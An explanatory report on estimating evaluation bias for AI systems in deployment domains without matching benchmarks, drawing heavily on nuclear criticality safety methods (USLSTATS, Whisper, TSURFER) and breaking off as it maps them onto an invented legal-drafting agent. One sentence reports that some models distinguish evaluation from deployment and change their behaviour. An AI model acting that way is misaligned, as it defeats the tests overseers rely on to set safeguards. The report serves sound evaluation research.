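# Estimating AI evaluation bias in deployment domains without matching benchmarks

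## Evaluation bias and the problem of uncovered domains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers run their systems on benchmarks. They, their customers and regulators then use the scores to predict how a system will behave elsewhere, such as in a hospital, in a law firm or in the hands of a criminal. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Evaluation bias is the benchmark-based prediction for a domain minus the actual value there, which gives the size and direction of the error. "Bias" here means systematic error in the statistical sense, not social prejudice.

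A deployment domain is a defined combination of users, inputs, tools and success standard. For example, a bank's customers might write to an AI assistant about card payments, where the assistant can read their accounts and success means solving the customer's problem. Changing the users or the tools makes it a different domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) treats the domain as part of the claim. Its case is automated driving, where a safety record covers the roads, weather and traffic in which the cars drove, and a statement about other roads needs further evidence.

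In a measured domain, evaluators know both the prediction and the real outcome, so they can calculate the bias by subtraction. An uncovered domain has no matching benchmark, so evaluators have to infer the bias, if they can estimate it at all.

The sign of the bias matters as much as its size. Suppose a benchmark leads the bank to expect its assistant to resolve 80% of requests, but the assistant resolves 70%, a bias of +10 percentage points (all figures for the bank are invented). The bank then has too few staff to handle the failed requests, and customers act on wrong answers. A bias of −10 points would have done little harm, perhaps delaying the bank's adoption of a useful product.

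For dangerous capabilities, underestimates are more harmful than overestimates. If a laboratory's test predicts that novices working with a model will succeed in 10% of attempts at some cyberattack, and they actually succeed in 25%, the bias is −15 points, and the laboratory has chosen its safeguards for the lower figure. An overestimate would have led to needless restrictions on a fairly harmless model. The same applies to rates of misbehaviour and anything else that people want to be low. Underestimates are a particular concern because some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report, mentions.

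### Why more test items do not remove bias

A score comes from a limited number of items, and a different sample of items would have given a somewhat different score, which is called sampling error. Variance measures such scatter as the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the quantity's original units. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over hypothetical repetitions of the test. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is 2 percentage points for 80% on 400 items.

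A 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, in this case from 76% to 84%. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, meaning the success rate on the population of items from which the test items came.

With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the interval narrows to 79.2–80.8%, but the bank's assistant still resolves 70% of requests. The mean squared error of an estimate equals its variance plus its squared bias. Increasing the number of items 25-fold, from 400 to 10,000, therefore reduces the typical error (the square root of that sum) only from 10.2 points to 10.0.

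*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions under which a score supports a conclusion about unseen cases. The test data must be independent of the model, so developers must not have trained on them. The items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Even when these conditions are met, the score supports conclusions only about the distribution that produced the items.

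NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the result depends on which questions were chosen for the test. Running the same question many times reduces the uncertainty from inconsistent answers to that question, but not the uncertainty from differences between questions. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and the bank's customers may ask different kinds of questions.

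### How a domain can differ from the test

Suppose 80% of the benchmark's requests are short and 20% are long, and the assistant succeeds on 90% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Its overall success rate is then the predicted 80%. At least three explanations could account for the drop to the bank's 70%.

- The mix of inputs differs. The bank's customers send 60% short requests and 40% long ones. The assistant is exactly as good at each as it was in the test, and 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70.
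- The relation between input and outcome differs. The mix is the same, but the bank's account software often times out, so success falls to 80% on short requests and 30% on long ones.
- The standard of success differs. The assistant writes the same answers, and the benchmark's grader would still pass 80% of them, but customers accept only seven in eight of those.

The bias is +10 points under each explanation, so the total cannot show which one is true. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss this as a problem of identification. When incompatible explanations imply the same observations, collecting more observations of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct. For instance, the same number of reported disease cases could result from many infections of which doctors detect few, or from fewer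 infections of which they detect most. A different kind of evidence would help. The bank could record the length of each request and have the benchmark's grader mark a sample of answers from the bank's assistant.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a formal way to divide the gap between changes in the mix of inputs and changes in the input–outcome relation. The method was built to compare training data with deployment, but the same arithmetic works for a benchmark. A model's performance on the *same* input can be compared in two places only if the input occurs in both, so the method first constructs a shared distribution of inputs that are reasonably common on both sides. In practice, this means training a classifier to guess which side an input came from and giving most weight to inputs it cannot place with confidence. The method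 then changes the mix from the original to the shared one while holding the input–outcome relation fixed, swaps in the deployment relation on that shared mix, and finally moves to the full deployment mix. The three changes in error add up to the whole gap.

Their running example is a model trained to predict employment from West Virginia census data and then used in Maryland. Its accuracy may drop because Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the old data can help. It may also drop because people with the same recorded characteristics are employed at different rates in Maryland, which calls for new labels or better variables. Or Maryland may have groups that are rare in West Virginia, which requires surveying those groups.

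The decomposition uses one measure of error throughout, so evaluators have to account separately for a change in the standard of success, which is easy to overlook. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark where an answer is correct if the right label is among five guesses. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full marks for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It gets no marks for guessing two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all of these would be sensible guesses for a dog sitting in a street. A user who wants sensible suggestions would give the second answer the higher mark.

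### No transfer without an assumption

Social scientists have long discussed such differences as questions of external validity. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, cite two definitions. Campbell and Stanley asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect can be generalized to. Under Manski's stricter definition, an experiment has external validity if its outcomes have the same distribution as those of the actual programme. A benchmark that met this definition would have zero evaluation bias. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide external validity into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. These categories fit the bank fairly well, since its customers are the population, their acceptance is the outcome, and the slow software is part of the context.

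*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses "internal validity" to mean that agents that score high on a benchmark really are capable and those that score low are not. Whether a problem affects internal validity depends on what the benchmark sets out to measure. A cap on the amount of text an agent may produce can distort a measurement of its underlying capability. If the benchmark explicitly measures the agent *with* that cap, the score is sound, and the problem arises when someone deploys the agent without it.

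Freiesleben and Zezulka express the central point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M(F) of a set of models, together with assumptions A, yield the inference I. Without A, no conclusion about deployment follows from the measurements, however good they are.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on Nelson Goodman's point about induction that any set of observations fits rival generalizations, which agree on every case so far but disagree on the next. If a legal benchmark supplies the relevant text with each question, a high score fits both "this model is good at legal reasoning" and "this model is good at answering legal questions when given the relevant text". These descriptions predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current authorities. Adding another thousand items from the same template would not show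 which description is right, because both predict the same results on those items.

Reynolds adds that a prediction can combine results from several studies only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if someone supplies evidence that accounts for the differences. The bank might have one study in which the bare model did well on a benchmark and another in which human reviewers caught most of the errors in AI drafts. Even if both studies are sound, the bank may not be able to combine them, because the reviewers may have worked on a different system's drafts, for other customers, under a looser definition of error.

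Prediction can still work. The assumption can have strong or weak support, and Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion until the support is adequate. Getting people to state the assumption may be harder. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature consists mostly of "threats", lists of what may go wrong, and contains few "licensing assumptions", conditions that would permit a transfer if they held. Their explanation is that citing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack. AI evaluation also has the opposite fault. Keller, Steed and Bergman say in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the AI centre at NIST, that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", and they list as an open question how well evaluations before deployment predict what happens after it.

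### Reweighting, borrowing and extrapolating

How demanding the assumption is depends on what the available tests contain. The easiest situation is one where the test contains the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, and people of a given age respond alike in both, one takes the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and averages the effects using New York's ages. The bank can do the same with short and long requests and arrive at 70% before it deploys anything. (For single test items the corresponding multipliers are importance weights.)

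The reweighting has to use the right variable, though. In a variant of the example, the researchers know people's language skills instead of their ages. Skill is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect the treatment or the outcome. If the cities differ in skill for reasons other than age, the Los Angeles average applies to the other city without adjustment, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The bank could make the same mistake by reweighting by request length if its customers write long requests only because the contact form asks for details, and those requests are no harder than short ones.

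Reweighting also needs overlap between the benchmark and the deployment domain, so a benchmark with no requests in Polish cannot be reweighted to include them. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) gives the example of applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, where the type of hospital separates the two groups completely and so cannot be among the variables used for adjustment. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) also makes this overlap a formal condition of transport.

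The remaining option is to borrow bias estimates from related domains. For example, an insurer and a telephone company may already run the same assistant and know the evaluation bias in their own domains. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* describes an informal version of this, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called "proximal similarity". Researchers rank other people, places and times by how similar they are to those in the study, and generalize with more confidence to the most similar ones.

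Quantifying the gradient requires covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their respective means. Covariance is positive when the quantities tend to be high together and low together, and zero when there is no such tendency. Suppose evaluators expect the biases at the bank and the insurer to scatter around the same known mean, each with a standard deviation of 6 points and therefore a variance of 36. The variance of the difference between the biases is 36 + 36 minus twice their covariance. If the covariance is 27, this variance is 18, and using the insurer's bias as an estimate of the bank's typically gives an error of 4.2 points. If the covariance is zero, the variance is 72 and the typical error is 8.5 points. Borrowing from an unrelated domain is therefore worse than using the general mean, which has a typical error of 6 points.

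Biases covary because domains share error sources, such as unclear instructions or tools that behave differently in the test. Engineers in nuclear criticality safety, who often lack experiments that match the system in front of them, developed three calculations on this basis:

- similarity weighting, which averages measured biases and lets the more similar domains count for more;
- uncertainty propagation, which computes how uncertain a result is from the uncertainty of everything that enters it;
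- least-squares adjustment, which revises the estimated error sources to fit the measured biases and computes the unknown bias from the revised values.

All of them assume that the shared sources act in the uncovered domain much as they do in the measured ones, and that the residual bias those sources do not explain is small or at least of known size. Reynolds warns that asserting similarity is no substitute for evidence of it. Unrecorded error sources are a particular danger. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for the error they cause. If an omitted factor contributes to the outcome and covaries with the recorded predictor, the fitted slope is off by the factor's effect times the ratio of that covariance to the predictor's variance. Suppose clearly written requests raise real success and, in the measured domains, happen to accompany high benchmark scores. The slope of a line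 fitted to scores and outcomes will then include some of the effect of clear writing, so the line will overestimate success in a domain with high scores and muddled requests.

Extrapolation is harder still. Suppose the bank wants the assistant to move money without an employee's approval, but an employee approved each transfer in every measured domain. The bank then can't estimate from the data how removing approval would change the bias. Bareinboim and Pearl describe the limiting case of applying results from one population to another: if nothing is known about the relationship between the two, "no transfer can be justified". Knowledge from outside the data may still help, such as an understanding of which mistakes the employees used to stop. A 95% interval calculated from the measured domains would be no wider than before, because it allows only for the errors included in the calculation.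 The bank would have to measure the bias under the new condition, perhaps in a pilot limited to a few hundred small transfers.

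## Nuclear criticality safety: three bias estimates for uranium waste

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. At k = 1 the chain reaction sustains itself and the system is critical. Below 1 the reaction dies out. Anyone who stores uranium waste has to keep k below 1. A safety evaluation must show that k stays below 1 under normal and credible abnormal conditions, according to *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (Clarity, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

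Engineers compute k with codes that follow simulated neutrons through a model of the containers. To measure a code's error, they run it on critical experiments, which are carefully documented laboratory assemblies with k at or very near 1. The bias is the computed k minus the measured k, the same sign convention as for evaluation bias. If the code gives 0.997 for an experiment with a measured k of 1.000, the bias is −0.003, or −300 pcm (1 pcm is 0.00001). A negative bias is the dangerous kind, because the real system is closer to criticality than the code calculates.

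For a planned operation, engineers set an upper subcritical limit, and the computed k must stay below it. They calculate the limit by subtracting from 1 an allowance for negative bias, an allowance for the uncertainty of that bias, and usually a further administrative margin. They do not raise the limit if the bias is positive, meaning that the code overestimates k.

The planned operation has no measured k, and the available experiments may not resemble it. *A Comparison of Sensitivity/Uncertainty-Based Upper Subcritical Limit Estimates*, by Perfetti, Busch and colleagues, works through a case from the appendix of a US validation standard. The case is an array of 5-gallon buckets of uranyl fluoride waste, with the uranium enriched to 5% uranium-235. The waste is normally fairly dry, with about 80 hydrogen atoms per fissile atom. In the accident scenario, water gets in and raises the ratio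 to about 600. Hydrogen slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so the computed k rises from 0.38 to 0.87.

### Which experiments resemble the buckets

A cross-section measures how likely a nucleus is to react with a neutron of a given energy, for instance by absorbing it or by splitting. Physicists know some cross-sections precisely and others poorly, and the codes take all of them from published data libraries. Perfetti and colleagues consider it reasonable to attribute most of the bias to these data, because modern codes make few other approximations. If so, the cross-sections are the shared error sources, and an experiment that depends on the same uncertain cross-sections as the buckets should have a similar bias.

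To make this exact, one needs the sensitivity of k to each cross-section Σ:

S = (∂k/k) / (∂Σ/Σ)

This is the percentage change in k for a 1% change in Σ. The measured k of an experiment stays where it is, so a change in the computed k is also a change in the bias. Let S₁ be the row of all sensitivities of the buckets and S₂ the row for an experiment. The covariance matrix C holds the variance of each cross-section on its diagonal and the covariances between cross-sections elsewhere. The variance in the buckets' k that comes from the nuclear data is

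σ₁² = S₁ · C · S₁ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a row into a column. This is uncertainty propagation, and nuclear engineers call it the sandwich equation. With the experiment's sensitivities on one side, the same formula gives the variance that the two systems share:

σ₁,₂² = S₁ · C · S₂ᵀ

The similarity index divides the shared variance by the two standard deviations:

c_k = σ₁,₂² / (σ₁ · σ₂)

In an example with invented figures, only two cross-sections matter, and their uncertainties are independent, at 1% and 2%. The buckets have sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.4 to them, and the experiment has 0.8 and 0.3. In squared percentages, the buckets' variance is 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 4 = 1, and the experiment's is 0.8² × 1 + 0.3² × 4 = 1, so each k has a standard deviation of 1%. The shared variance is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.96, so c_k is 0.96. The index works like a correlation coefficient. At 1, any error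 in the data moves both values of k in a fixed proportion, and at 0 the two systems share no uncertainty from the data.

The required c_k is set by convention, backed by experience. Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues report in *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety* that, under the accepted rule at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an experiment with c_k above 0.9 represents the application well enough. An experiment between 0.8 and 0.9 is only marginally similar, and the rule discourages using anything lower. Perfetti and colleagues cite work by Broadhead and others that calls for at least 20 experiments above 0.80, and NRC guidance that recommends "multiple" experiments above 0.90 or 0.95.

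An operator who has too few similar experiments must show that the analysis accounts for the most important sources of uncertainty, lower the limit by an additional margin, or do both. For the buckets, Perfetti and colleagues found enough experiments with similarity above 0.90 in both states, but none above 0.95 for the dry state. Whether the dry buckets need an extra margin therefore depends on the reviewer's threshold. There is no agreed formula for the size of that margin. *Comparative Analysis of Confidence Metrics for Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Abdel-Khalik, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a report from Oak Ridge and Purdue University, says that analysts often choose such margins heuristically.

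### USLSTATS: reading a trend at full similarity

USLSTATS, part of Oak Ridge's SCALE software, plots each experiment's ratio of computed to measured k against its c_k with the application and fits a straight line. It then takes the line's value at c_k = 1, because an experiment that shared every source of uncertainty with the buckets should have the same bias. If the fitted ratio were 0.999 at c_k = 0.8 and 0.998 at c_k = 0.9, it would be 0.997 at c_k = 1, a bias of about −0.003 for an application near criticality. The program estimates the uncertainty from the scatter of the experiments around the line.

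No real experiment has a c_k of exactly 1, so the bias read from the line at that value is always an extrapolation. The extrapolation is short if many experiments lie above 0.95 and longer if the most similar ones reach only 0.9. Fitting the line also treats similarity as a physical property that causes bias, but experiments with equal c_k can differ from the buckets in quite different cross-sections.

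### Whisper: weighting towards the worst case

Whisper, which researchers at Los Alamos developed, weights experiments by similarity. If c_i is an experiment's c_k with the application, its weight is

w_i = max(0, (c_i − c_acc) / (c_max − c_acc))

where c_max is the highest c_k in the library and c_acc is the lowest one that the program accepts. The best match gets a weight of 1. With c_max = 0.95 and c_acc = 0.85, an experiment at 0.90 gets 0.5, and everything at or below 0.85 gets nothing.

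Whisper sets c_acc automatically, lowering it until the weights add up to w_min + w_penalty × (1 − c_max), where c_max is the best match. Seo and colleagues used 25 for w_min and 100 for w_penalty in their calculations, so a best match of 0.95 requires a total weight of 30, and a poorer best match of 0.85 requires 40.

Ordinary similarity weighting would now take the weighted average of the biases. Whisper uses the weights to build a distribution of worst cases. Each experiment contributes a normal distribution centred on its own bias, with a spread that reflects the uncertainty of the measurement and of the experiment's description. Imagine drawing one value from each of these distributions, discarding some draws from low-weight experiments, and keeping only the most adverse value that remains. Let F_i(x) be the probability that a draw from experiment i underestimates k by no more than x.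 The probability that the worst draw is no worse than x is then the product, over all experiments, of

1 − w_i · (1 − F_i(x))

The calculational margin, m, is the value of x at which this product reaches the desired level, such as 99%. Perfetti and colleagues explain that m is an estimate of the largest bias the application is likely to have and cannot be compared directly with the bias from USLSTATS.

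The full limit is 1 minus m, minus a margin for the remaining uncertainty in the nuclear data, minus a margin for undetected software errors, minus the administrative margin. Whisper's developers suggest 0.005 for software errors. In the bucket comparison, Perfetti and colleagues set the software margin to zero and left out the administrative margin to make the programs easier to compare.

### TSURFER: adjusting the nuclear data

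TSURFER, also part of SCALE, asks which errors in the cross-sections would explain the biases seen in the experiments. Its method is generalised linear least squares. It looks for the adjusted cross-sections α′ that make this sum as small as possible:

(α′ − α)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α′ − α) + (k′ − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (k′ − m)

Here α stands for the published cross-sections, k′ for the experiments' values of k computed from the adjusted cross-sections, and m (not Whisper's margin m) for the measured values of k. V is the covariance matrix of the experimental errors. The first term penalises large changes to the cross-sections, especially those known precisely. The second penalises disagreement with the experiments, especially the precise ones.

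If k responds linearly to the cross-sections, the solution is a formula. Let d be the list of the experiments' biases (computed minus measured), K the matrix of variances that the experiments share with one another, and q the row of variances that the application shares with each experiment. Every entry of K and q is a product of the form S₁ · C · S₂ᵀ. The adjusted k of the application and its adjusted variance are

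k₁′ = k₁ − q (K + V)⁻¹ d

σ₁′² = σ₁² − q (K + V)⁻¹ qᵀ

The estimated bias is k₁ − k₁′. (Seo and colleagues at one point define it as the adjusted value minus the original, but their worked figures use the sign convention given here.) The algebra isn't specific to neutrons, so one can try it on AI systems.

With a single experiment, the matrices become single numbers. In the invented example above, the buckets and the experiment both have k near 1. If the experiment's computed k is 0.5% too low and its experimental error has a standard deviation of 0.2% (a variance of 0.04), the estimated bias of the buckets is 0.96 / (1 + 0.04) × (−0.5%) = −0.46%. The variance for the buckets falls from 1 to 1 − 0.96²/1.04 = 0.114, and the standard deviation from 1% to 0.34%.

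For the real buckets, the program used 315 experiments and adjusted many cross-sections at once. The largest changes, up to 26%, were to the rate at which uranium-235 captures neutrons with energies between 1 and 100 keV. The published uncertainty in this range is as high as 34%, which makes a 26% change less drastic than it sounds.

TSURFER estimates a bias but has no established way to turn it into a safety limit with a stated confidence. Perfetti had earlier proposed

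limit = 1 + min(0, β) − κ · σ₁′ − administrative margin

where β is the estimated bias and κ is a tolerance factor. For the buckets, κ is large enough to cover 99% of cases with 99% confidence.

### What the programs give for the buckets

The comparison by Perfetti and colleagues produced these figures:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Computed k, SCALE's neutron code | 0.37746 | 0.87079 |
| Computed k, Los Alamos's neutron code | 0.37639 | 0.87225 |
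| Bias, TSURFER | −0.00282 | −0.00165 |
| Bias, USLSTATS | −0.00214 | −0.00421 |
| Limit, USLSTATS | 0.9822 | 0.9829 |
| Limit, Whisper | 0.9759 | 0.9800 |
| Limit, TSURFER | 0.9939 | 0.9953 |
| Limit, TSURFER with the uncertainty before adjustment | 0.9777 | 0.9657 |

The two bias estimates are close for the dry buckets, but when water enters, the USLSTATS estimate almost doubles and the TSURFER estimate shrinks by about two-fifths. Nobody has measured k for these buckets, so nobody knows which estimate is more accurate. USLSTATS used a larger number of highly similar experiments for the wet state, while TSURFER applied one set of data adjustments to both states. Perfetti and colleagues decline to say which estimate is better.

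The limits differ by up to 0.018 in the dry state, far more than the biases do, and almost all of the difference comes from the allowance for uncertainty. TSURFER subtracts 0.0028 for bias and 0.0033 for uncertainty there, whereas USLSTATS subtracts 0.0021 and 0.0157. TSURFER's allowance is small because the adjustment cut the nuclear data uncertainty to between 10% and 20% of its original size. Putting the original uncertainty back into the same formula raises the allowance to 0.0195 for the dry buckets and 0.0327 for the wet ones, which lowers the limits to 0.9777 and 0.9657. The recalculated limit is the lowest of the three for the wet buckets, but Whisper's is slightly lower for the dry ones, although Perfetti and colleagues describe the recalculated limits as more conservative than those of the other two programs.

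TSURFER's high limits are therefore reasonable only if the experiments justify such a large cut in uncertainty. Its variance formula assumes that C is right, that k responds linearly, and that the experimental errors are no larger than V allows. Whisper used its own library of 1,100 experiments, while the other two programs used 315, so some of the gap between its figures and theirs may come from the libraries.

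The choice makes no difference for the buckets, because their computed k is at most 0.872, well below the strictest limit in the table. It would matter for an operation with a computed k of 0.985, which would pass under TSURFER and fail under the other two.

### Tests against known biases

Perfetti and Rearden (2019), in *Estimating Code Biases for Criticality Safety Applications with Few Relevant Benchmarks*, studied USLSTATS, Whisper and TSURFER on several applications with only a few relevant experiments. To check accuracy, they also ran the methods on critical experiments with known biases and on cases from a blind benchmark study. They then looked at how consistent the estimates were when they varied the model parameters, the covariance library and the set of experiments. Consistency matters when there are few relevant experiments, since an estimate that depends heavily on one experiment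 is fragile even if it happens to be right. They add that licensing has typically not used data assimilation, the family of methods that includes TSURFER, and they explore a way to address concerns about its reliability.

Abdel-Khalik and colleagues then built a toy model in which they set the true errors themselves. It has two cross-sections, each with a 1% uncertainty, and 40 experiments. The application has a computed k of 0.9856 and a true k of 1, so the bias is −1,440 pcm. Averaging the 40 experiments' biases gives −636 pcm, less than half the true bias. TSURFER gives −1,440 pcm with a standard deviation of 108 pcm. Covering 95% of the remaining uncertainty requires a margin of 1,440 + 1.65 × 108 = 1,618 pcm. Whisper's margin is 2,023 pcm, which is safe but larger than necessary. A simpler method, which adds 1.65 pooled standard deviations to the average bias, gives a margin of 1,516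 pcm and covers only 76% of that uncertainty.

This test strongly favors TSURFER because the model is linear, there are 40 experiments for two unknowns, and the covariance matrix is exactly right. Real libraries contain many more cross-sections than there are experiments, so many different adjustments fit the experiments equally well. Suppose an experiment responds equally to two cross-sections and the application responds only to the first. The first is correct and the second is 1% too high, so the experiment's calculated k is 1% too high. Least squares can't distinguish the two cross-sections, so it attributes half the error to each. It then changes the application's k by 0.5%, although the original value was correct. The adjusted variance allows for such mistakes, but a good fit to the experiments does not show that the new prediction is better than the old one.

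A harder test used 62 experiments with uranium fuel. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues left out each experiment in turn, treated it as the application, and calculated its margin from the other 61. Whisper's total margin exceeded the true bias every time. TSURFER's margin, which included a fixed 500 pcm for unknown modelling errors, did so 61 times. The exception was the experiment with by far the largest underestimate of k, −1,030 pcm.

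The last 17 rows in the printed list of the 62 experiments repeat the figures of 17 earlier rows under different names. The version by Seo and colleagues has the same repetition. This may be a printing error. But if the calculations used those rows, the test was easier than it looks, because a copy of the hidden result often remained among the other 61.

### The size of the sensitivities

Abdel-Khalik and colleagues' main objection to c_k is that it compares the proportions of the sensitivities but ignores their size. In the invented example, doubling both of the buckets' sensitivities, to 1.2 and 0.8, doubles the shared variance to 1.92 and the buckets' standard deviation to 2%, but leaves c_k at 0.96. Any error in the nuclear data now moves the buckets' k twice as far. Least squares accounts for this, and its estimate changes from −0.46% to −0.92%. USLSTATS and Whisper receive the same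 c_k and experimental biases as before, so their bias terms do not change, which is an error on the dangerous side.

The toy model contains a clear case. Two of its experiments have nearly the same similarity to the application, with c_k at 0.91 and 0.92, but their biases are −450 and −1,070 pcm. The uncertainty from nuclear data is 520 pcm in the first and 1,700 in the second, against 1,500 for the application. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues also took an artificial problem with nine experiments and ten parameters and multiplied the application's sensitivities by 0.5 and by 2. The true k changed and TSURFER's limit moved, while Whisper's did not. (For this test they left out Whisper's separate margin for nuclear data, which does depend on the application's sensitivities.)

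They suggest scaling the biases by the size of each experiment's sensitivities. In the toy model, one could multiply each bias by the ratio of the application's data uncertainty to the experiment's. The −450 pcm bias would become about −1,300, much closer to the true −1,440, but the −1,070 would become about −940, slightly worse. The scaling would also nearly triple the first experiment's measurement error. This correction takes little work but still needs several good experiments.

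### More experiments, larger margins

The objection to Whisper is that its product formula gives a larger margin as experiments are added, even when they all agree. If all experiments have the same bias, the same uncertainty and full weight, one experiment needs a margin of 1.65 standard deviations beyond the bias to cover 95% of the draws. Two experiments need 1.95, because the worse of two draws tends to lie further out than a single draw, and 25 need 2.87. In ordinary statistics, 25 measurements that agree make an estimate more certain. Whisper's limit on total weight stops the growth, but Abdel-Khalik and colleagues regard that limit as a heuristic without a statistical basis.

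The weights also had little effect. In the toy model, Whisper's margin barely changed when Abdel-Khalik and colleagues gave all 40 experiments equal weight, or when they kept only the two most adverse ones. A test with 29 plutonium solutions gave a similar result. (Some printed figures for that test are inconsistent, with TSURFER's margin given as 785 pcm in one place and 615 pcm in another.) An adverse experiment largely determines the margin as long as it has any appreciable weight. The cut-off c_acc matters more because it determines whether such an experiment is included. In the test with 62 uranium experiments, the margins for the groups with cut-offs of 0.94 and 0.81 differed by about 500 pcm.

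None of this makes Whisper unsafe. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues accept that its estimates are conservative, and it was the program that still covered the −1,030 pcm experiment. But an operator gets little reward for good new experiments, because commissioning a very similar and very precise one hardly raises the limit if an older, poorer experiment still produces the worst draws.

### Errors outside the nuclear data

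TSURFER has the opposite weakness. It attributes the experiments' biases to nuclear data and to experimental errors of the stated size, but some biases have other causes, such as a wrong dimension in the model of an experiment. These causes, which Abdel-Khalik and colleagues call modelling errors, contribute to the residual bias that shared error sources don't explain.

An application may have such an error of its own, which no amount of data from other experiments would reveal. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues think this probably explains the −1,030 pcm experiment. The error may instead be in the experiments. If a faulty description of the geometry raises the computed k of the single invented experiment by 0.4%, its bias becomes −0.1%, although the nuclear data still contribute −0.5%. TSURFER's estimate for the buckets then shrinks from −0.46% to −0.09%. The standard deviation stays at 0.34%,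 because the formula for the adjusted variance does not contain d. The harm is greatest when the faulty experiment is very similar to the application, because least squares then applies most of the experiment's bias to the application.

TSURFER rejects experiments whose computed and measured values disagree too strongly. That would not help here, because the fault brought the two values closer together. Abdel-Khalik and colleagues also point out that the published uncertainties of cross-sections are larger than the disagreements seen in experiments, so a result can pass as consistent when something is wrong with it. The fixed 500 pcm is meant to cover such errors, but it was too small once in the test.

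### Coverage mapping

The Oak Ridge report recommends physics-guided coverage mapping as the alternative. Abdel-Khalik, Hawari and Wang (2015), in *Physics-guided Coverage Mapping (PCM)*, define coverage as the portion of an application's prior uncertainty that the available experiments can explain. They model an experiment as f(x, u) and a reactor as g(x, v), where x is the set of physics parameters they share, such as cross-sections, and u and v are their separate design parameters, such as geometry and materials. The conventional approach adjusts x until f fits the measurements, then runs g with the adjusted x. Coverage mapping is meant to use simulations of both systems to carry biases from the experiment to the reactor directly, without adjusting x, a practice that many physicists dislike.

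Coverage also depends on how uncertain an experiment's measurements are, whereas c_k depends only on the sensitivities and the uncertainty of the cross-sections. An experiment with very uncertain measurements therefore has poor coverage even if it is otherwise a close match.

In the 2022 report, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues used coverage mapping to extend TSURFER. They estimated the modelling errors and treated them as another source of uncertainty, replacing the fixed 500 pcm. The new margins exceeded the true bias in every case analysed and were about 1% smaller than Whisper's. These margins also fell more slowly than TSURFER's as the number of experiments grew, because allowing for modelling errors limits how much each experiment can reduce the uncertainty.

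The result is promising, but the people reporting it are recommending their own method. Oak Ridge filed for a patent on it in September 2021, and the report refers readers to that filing for details. The demonstration also used the same kind of held-out comparison that had shown what TSURFER was missing, including the same −1,030 pcm experiment. A convincing test would use experiments that played no part in the method's development.

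In a related paper, Seo and colleagues, from the same group, make the same three criticisms but omit coverage mapping. For future work, they propose estimating the unrecognised errors by cross-validation, repeating the held-out test across the library and measuring how far the predictions miss. Those misses include errors of any origin, so they directly measure the residual bias, at least for systems like those in the library.

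## The three calculations applied to an AI system: a worked example

The AI agent and all the figures in the following example are invented. A short literature search in 2026 found no published AI evaluation that uses all three calculations together. The closest work it found, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), shares information between domains to improve estimates on a benchmark and on deployed agent traffic. It does not establish whether such estimates are reliable in a domain with no observed outcomes.

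Suppose a developer's agent repairs software and answers customer-support requests. In both domains, the developer knows the success rate predicted from benchmarks and the agent's actual success rate. A law firm now wants the agent to draft contracts. The developer's benchmarks suggest a success rate of 80%, but none of them tests legal drafting, and nobody has measured how often the agent succeeds at it.

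### Matching the parts

TSURFER, the nuclear adjustment program, already uses a suitable division. Williams, Broadhead and colleagues, in *TSURFER*, the program's manual, call a system with both a calculated and a measured value an "experiment", and one with only a calculated value an "application". The rest of the mapping is as follows:

| Criticality safety | AI evaluation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
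| Experiment | Measured domain | Software repair, customer support |
| Application | Uncovered domain | Legal drafting |
| Multiplication factor k | Success rate | 80% predicted for legal drafting |
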